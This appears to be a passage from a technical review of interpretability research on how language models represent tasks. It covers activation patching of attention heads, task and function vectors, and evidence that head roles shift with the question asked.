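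The head's location makes this conclusion more plausible. The head is in Qwen's first layer, so it can read only the tokens' starting vectors. Its output is a mixture of the words and numbers in the prompt. That mixture may well include "after" or "before", but it can't include anything the model computes over several layers.

Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so we can't tell whether the control's effect was really larger, only that the addition prompt had no visible advantage. The preprint also describes the control in two ways. In the glossary, the source and target prompts require the same computation, which here would mean subtraction in both. In an appendix, the control replaces the source with a different form of "the same computation", which could mean another *addition* prompt. In that case, a portable instruction to add would produce an equal rise. The rise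 in impossible answers favours Quirke's conclusion on either reading.

### The other transfers

Quirke lists eight representative cases in which restoring activations at the prompt's tokens repaired most of the damage. The next table shows what happened when those activations went into a different prompt. (Repair can exceed 1 when the restored score ends up slightly above the original.)

| Model | Prompts | Patched | Damage repaired | Change in source answer (nats) |
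|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Clock times | One head | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama | Number properties | One head | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama | Comparison | One head | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama | Comparison | Another head | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral | Dates | One head | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral | Dates | Five heads | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral | Comparison | One head | 0.95 | +0.126 |
| Mistral | Comparison | Five heads | 0.83 | +0.088 |

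None of the eight passed. For Llama's number properties and Mistral's dates, the source answer hardly moved, so the strict requirement that the top answer must change doesn't explain the failures. In the Mistral comparison prompts, the source answer did move, but it also moved in the controls. Patching the one head shifted the balance between the source answer and the correct one by 0.236 nats, and a control with the same comparison shifted it by 0.279 nats.

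These results include the full transfer test, with matched controls, for only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation.

### Whether the test could have succeeded

Quirke tried the method on two cases where a portable state was already known to exist, because repeated failures mean little if the method can't detect a success.

The first used a vector that makes Qwen perform a comparison task. When Quirke added it to prompts that didn't specify the task, the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt specified the opposite comparison, the rate stayed at zero. Supplying a missing instruction is easier than overriding one already in the prompt, and the failed transfers were all attempts to override one.

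For the second, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three training runs, which began from different random weights, produced perfect models, but a compact state in the residual stream carried the operation in only one of them. Pushing that state towards the opposite operation overrode the prompt at a rate of up to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random push. The other two runs had no such state, so they provide no evidence for or against the method.

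Both controls edited the residual stream, whereas the failed transfers replaced attention head outputs. Quirke has no example in a full-sized model where replacing a head's output overrides an explicit instruction, so we don't know whether the test would have detected a portable instruction in those heads. The test also did not cover MLP blocks or larger groups of heads.

A head's activation might also carry part of the instruction and still have little effect when moved alone. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a signal for subtraction, and the model subtracts whenever the total is positive. Replacing one head's 1 with −1 lowers the total from 10 to 8, so the model still subtracts.

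Quirke tried a residual-stream direction on more complicated sums in Qwen. In prompts of the form (a ± b) × c, a probe could easily decode whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Pushing activations along that direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate still extends up to 10.9 per cent. One way, the push hardly affected the output at all. Prompts of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result.

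### Task vectors

The best-known successful transfers involve in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty" without being told to give opposites.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model compresses the examples into a single vector, the task vector, and applies it to the new word. A researcher extracts this vector by running the model on a prompt with examples and saving the residual stream at the final arrow after some layer. She then gives the model a new prompt with no examples, such as "salty →", and replaces the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector. If the model answers "sweet", the vector has supplied the task.

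*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a variant of this procedure that averages the residual stream at the arrows over many prompts, which helps remove details of particular word pairs. It is less clear how the vector comes to encode the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted combination of the preceding examples.

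### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from a small number of attention heads. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of a task $t$, such as antonyms, and compute each head's average output at the last token, $\bar{a}_t$.
2. Make a second set of prompts, $\tilde{p}$, in which the examples have shuffled answers and so no longer demonstrate the task.
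3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}).$$

4. Average this effect over tasks and keep the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for one task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_t.$$

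The researcher adds the function vector $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt. A task vector instead replaces the existing activation at that token.

Todd and colleagues found that these vectors could trigger a task both in prompts without examples and in ordinary prose. They also tested whether a vector for capital cities just makes the model name some city. The vectors often contained information about the kind of answer required, but this information alone wasn't enough to reproduce them. To some extent, adding the vectors for two tasks also triggered a more complex task that combined them.

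These transfers successfully supply a task that the new prompt doesn't specify. They are good evidence that a model can reuse an internal state there, but most don't test whether that state can override an explicit instruction to do something else.

### How often the vectors work

The early studies used only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of vector on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation, using up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's accuracy when given the vector and no examples with its accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model–task combinations that reached each level.

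| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are somewhat inflated. For the second row, the researchers tried eight different numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, and kept the best result on 50 test words. With that many attempts, some settings will do well by luck.

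The function vector's effect depended heavily on how many heads it included. When Mistral-7B-v0.3 named capitals, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, more than a tenth of the model's total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translating *from* English also needed more heads than translating into it. This is relevant to Quirke's failures, which involved at most five heads at a time. Quirke's heads and tasks were different, but in some models five heads would have been far too few to transfer even a task as simple as naming capitals.

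Da Silva and colleagues conclude that neither method generalises. That seems fair if the aim is to control models dependably. It is harder to tell what the failures show about how models represent tasks, because the vector may have come from the wrong heads or gone into the wrong layer.

### Instructions and examples

The prompts "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt" and "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Egypt →" specify the same task. If a model has one internal representation of the task, both prompts should produce it.

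Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended function vectors to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so in step 2 they replaced the instruction with uninformative text of similar length or likelihood: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for another task. Adding the resulting vectors to prompts without instructions raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models.

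The vectors built from instructions and those built from examples relied on mostly different heads. The top 20 heads for each had 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. That is more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. Heads selected with instructions were fairly useful for building vectors from examples, but heads selected with examples were less useful for building vectors from instructions.

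Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they contain different information. However, in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues say they can't prove that no common representation exists. The effects of instructions were spread over more heads, so a cut-off of 20 heads leaves out more of whatever mechanism handles them. The two selections also used different kinds of bad prompt. Shuffled examples mislead the model, and a head that helps it overcome them may not help when the prompt contains a passage from Wikipedia instead.

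Yang, Li and colleagues found much more in common in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (ICML 2026). They passed each head's output through the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores, to see which words it favoured. Some heads favoured words that describe the task. For example, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favoured "cities" both on the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and on a prompt that gave examples of countries and capitals.

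Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73 per cent of these heads. The threshold for inclusion was low, since a head counted if one of its top ten words matched a list of task words on at least 10 per cent of the prompts. But Yang and colleagues also tested the heads by averaging their activations over prompts for a task, scaling them up, and patching them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not, even though related tasks use many of the same heads. The effect ranged from 10 to 90 per cent of task performance.

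The strength of these heads' outputs may explain why a model can answer a question correctly in one wording but not another. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the heads, and more strongly. When Yang and colleagues replaced the activations in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones, the model answered some of them correctly. This result calls for caution because the averages had to be scaled up, which may produce activations larger than the model would ever reach by itself.

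The two papers can both be right. Davidson and colleagues selected heads for their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues selected them for what they appear to represent, which is more likely to find heads that behave alike across prompts.

### Heads that matter and heads that stay the same

Opiełka and colleagues directly compared these two ways of selecting heads. They had already found that function vectors for the same relation are nearly perpendicular when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. They then searched for heads whose outputs depend on the relation regardless of the prompt's format.

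For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a table that had a 1 for each pair that shared a relation and a 0 for the rest. A head scores highly if its outputs on two antonym prompts are alike, even when one is multiple choice and the other is in French. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

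In all four models, none of the top five heads by this measure were among the top five by causal effect, and the two top-20 lists shared at most four heads. To compare what the two kinds of vector do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. Without intervention, the model tends to translate. When the final word was "salty", both kinds of vector could push Llama 3.1 70B towards the English antonym, "sweet", if the vectors came from open-ended English prompts.

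The prompt format a vector came from made a large difference only for function vectors. A function vector from French antonym prompts mainly promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet". Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 percentage points when they came from English prompts, 54 when they came from French prompts and 35 when they came from multiple-choice prompts. But concept vectors had little effect on prompts that contained no trace of the relation.

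The title *Causality ≠ Invariance* slightly overstates the contrast, because a rise of 49 points is a causal effect. It would be more accurate to say that these heads can strengthen a task already in the prompt but can't introduce one. Yang and colleagues' heads, which also behave alike across formats, could introduce a task. This may be because Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, while Opiełka and colleagues looked for one set that encodes all seven relations. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could miss heads specific to a single relation.

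### The same heads, reading different facts

Yang and colleagues' "cities" head favoured "companies" when the task was to name the company that makes a product. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026, preprint) studies this kind of change more systematically by keeping the facts in the prompt fixed and changing only the question.

Each prompt lists three numbered facts about a small network of made-up places, such as whether A links to B (fact 1) and whether B links to C (fact 2). The facts are followed by a question, either whether the link in fact 1 is present or whether the link in fact 2 is. To measure how strongly a head responds to a fact, Mohapatra and Bassett switched the link in that fact between present and absent and computed the average squared change in the head's output.

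They also changed the question without changing the text. They subtracted the average activation on "fact 1" questions from the average on "fact 2" questions, using prompts where both questions have the same answer. They added this difference to the residual stream before layer 12, from the fact number in the question to the end of the prompt. The table shows how two later heads in each model responded, and the written question asks about fact 1 in every case.

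| Model and head | Response to fact 1, before → after the edit | Response to fact 2, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, middle head | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, later head | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, middle head | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, later head | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The heads almost completely exchanged one fact for the other. On all 512 prompts where the two questions have different answers, each model answered the other question instead of the one in the text. On the 512 prompts where the answers agree, its answers stayed correct. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

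This edit overrode an explicit instruction in two full-sized models, and Quirke's experiments had no such result. But the edit was much broader. It changed the whole residual stream at several tokens, starting with the fact number, so it was probably close to replacing "1" with "2" in the prompt. It also changed which fact the model reads, not which operation it performs.

Another of Mohapatra and Bassett's experiments helps explain why moving a single head's output may do so little. With the edit still active, they restored one of the heads in the table to its original output, as if it were still reading fact 1. Although the edit had switched that head almost entirely to the other fact, restoring it undid only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of the edit's effect on the answer, so the answer hardly depended on that head alone.

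The heads' effects on later components changed too. Mohapatra and Bassett changed a head's output by a fixed amount and measured the response in later components. They asked the model either whether a two-step path exists or whether a direct link does. In the smallest of five models, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled when only the question changed. Knowing the model's current internal state also helped predict how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one. It reduced the squared error, compared with averaging over the two states, by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but only 5.0 per cent in Qwen.

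### What remains of a fixed role

A researcher who tested Gemma only on questions about fact 1 might call the later head in the table a "fact 1 head", while one who used only questions about fact 2 would call it a "fact 2 head". Their measurements would be sound, but neither label would describe what the head does on the other researcher's prompts.

The head's weights are the same in both cases, but it reads a different residual stream, which changes the positions it attends to and the information it copies. The description "responds to whichever fact the question is about" fits both sets of prompts. Heads could therefore still have fixed roles, but the result is evidence against defining a role by the content of a head's output on one prompt family. Similarly, the name movers in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" or "John" depending on signals from earlier heads.

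The broader description is more likely to be wrong but easier to test, because it predicts that the head will switch to fact 3 if the question is about fact 3. It doesn't specify what the head does when the answer depends on two facts, or when the prompt contains no numbered facts. Mohapatra and Bassett's fact-reading experiments cover only questions about facts 1 and 2, in short artificial prompts. A head that follows the question in those prompts may do something quite different in ordinary text.
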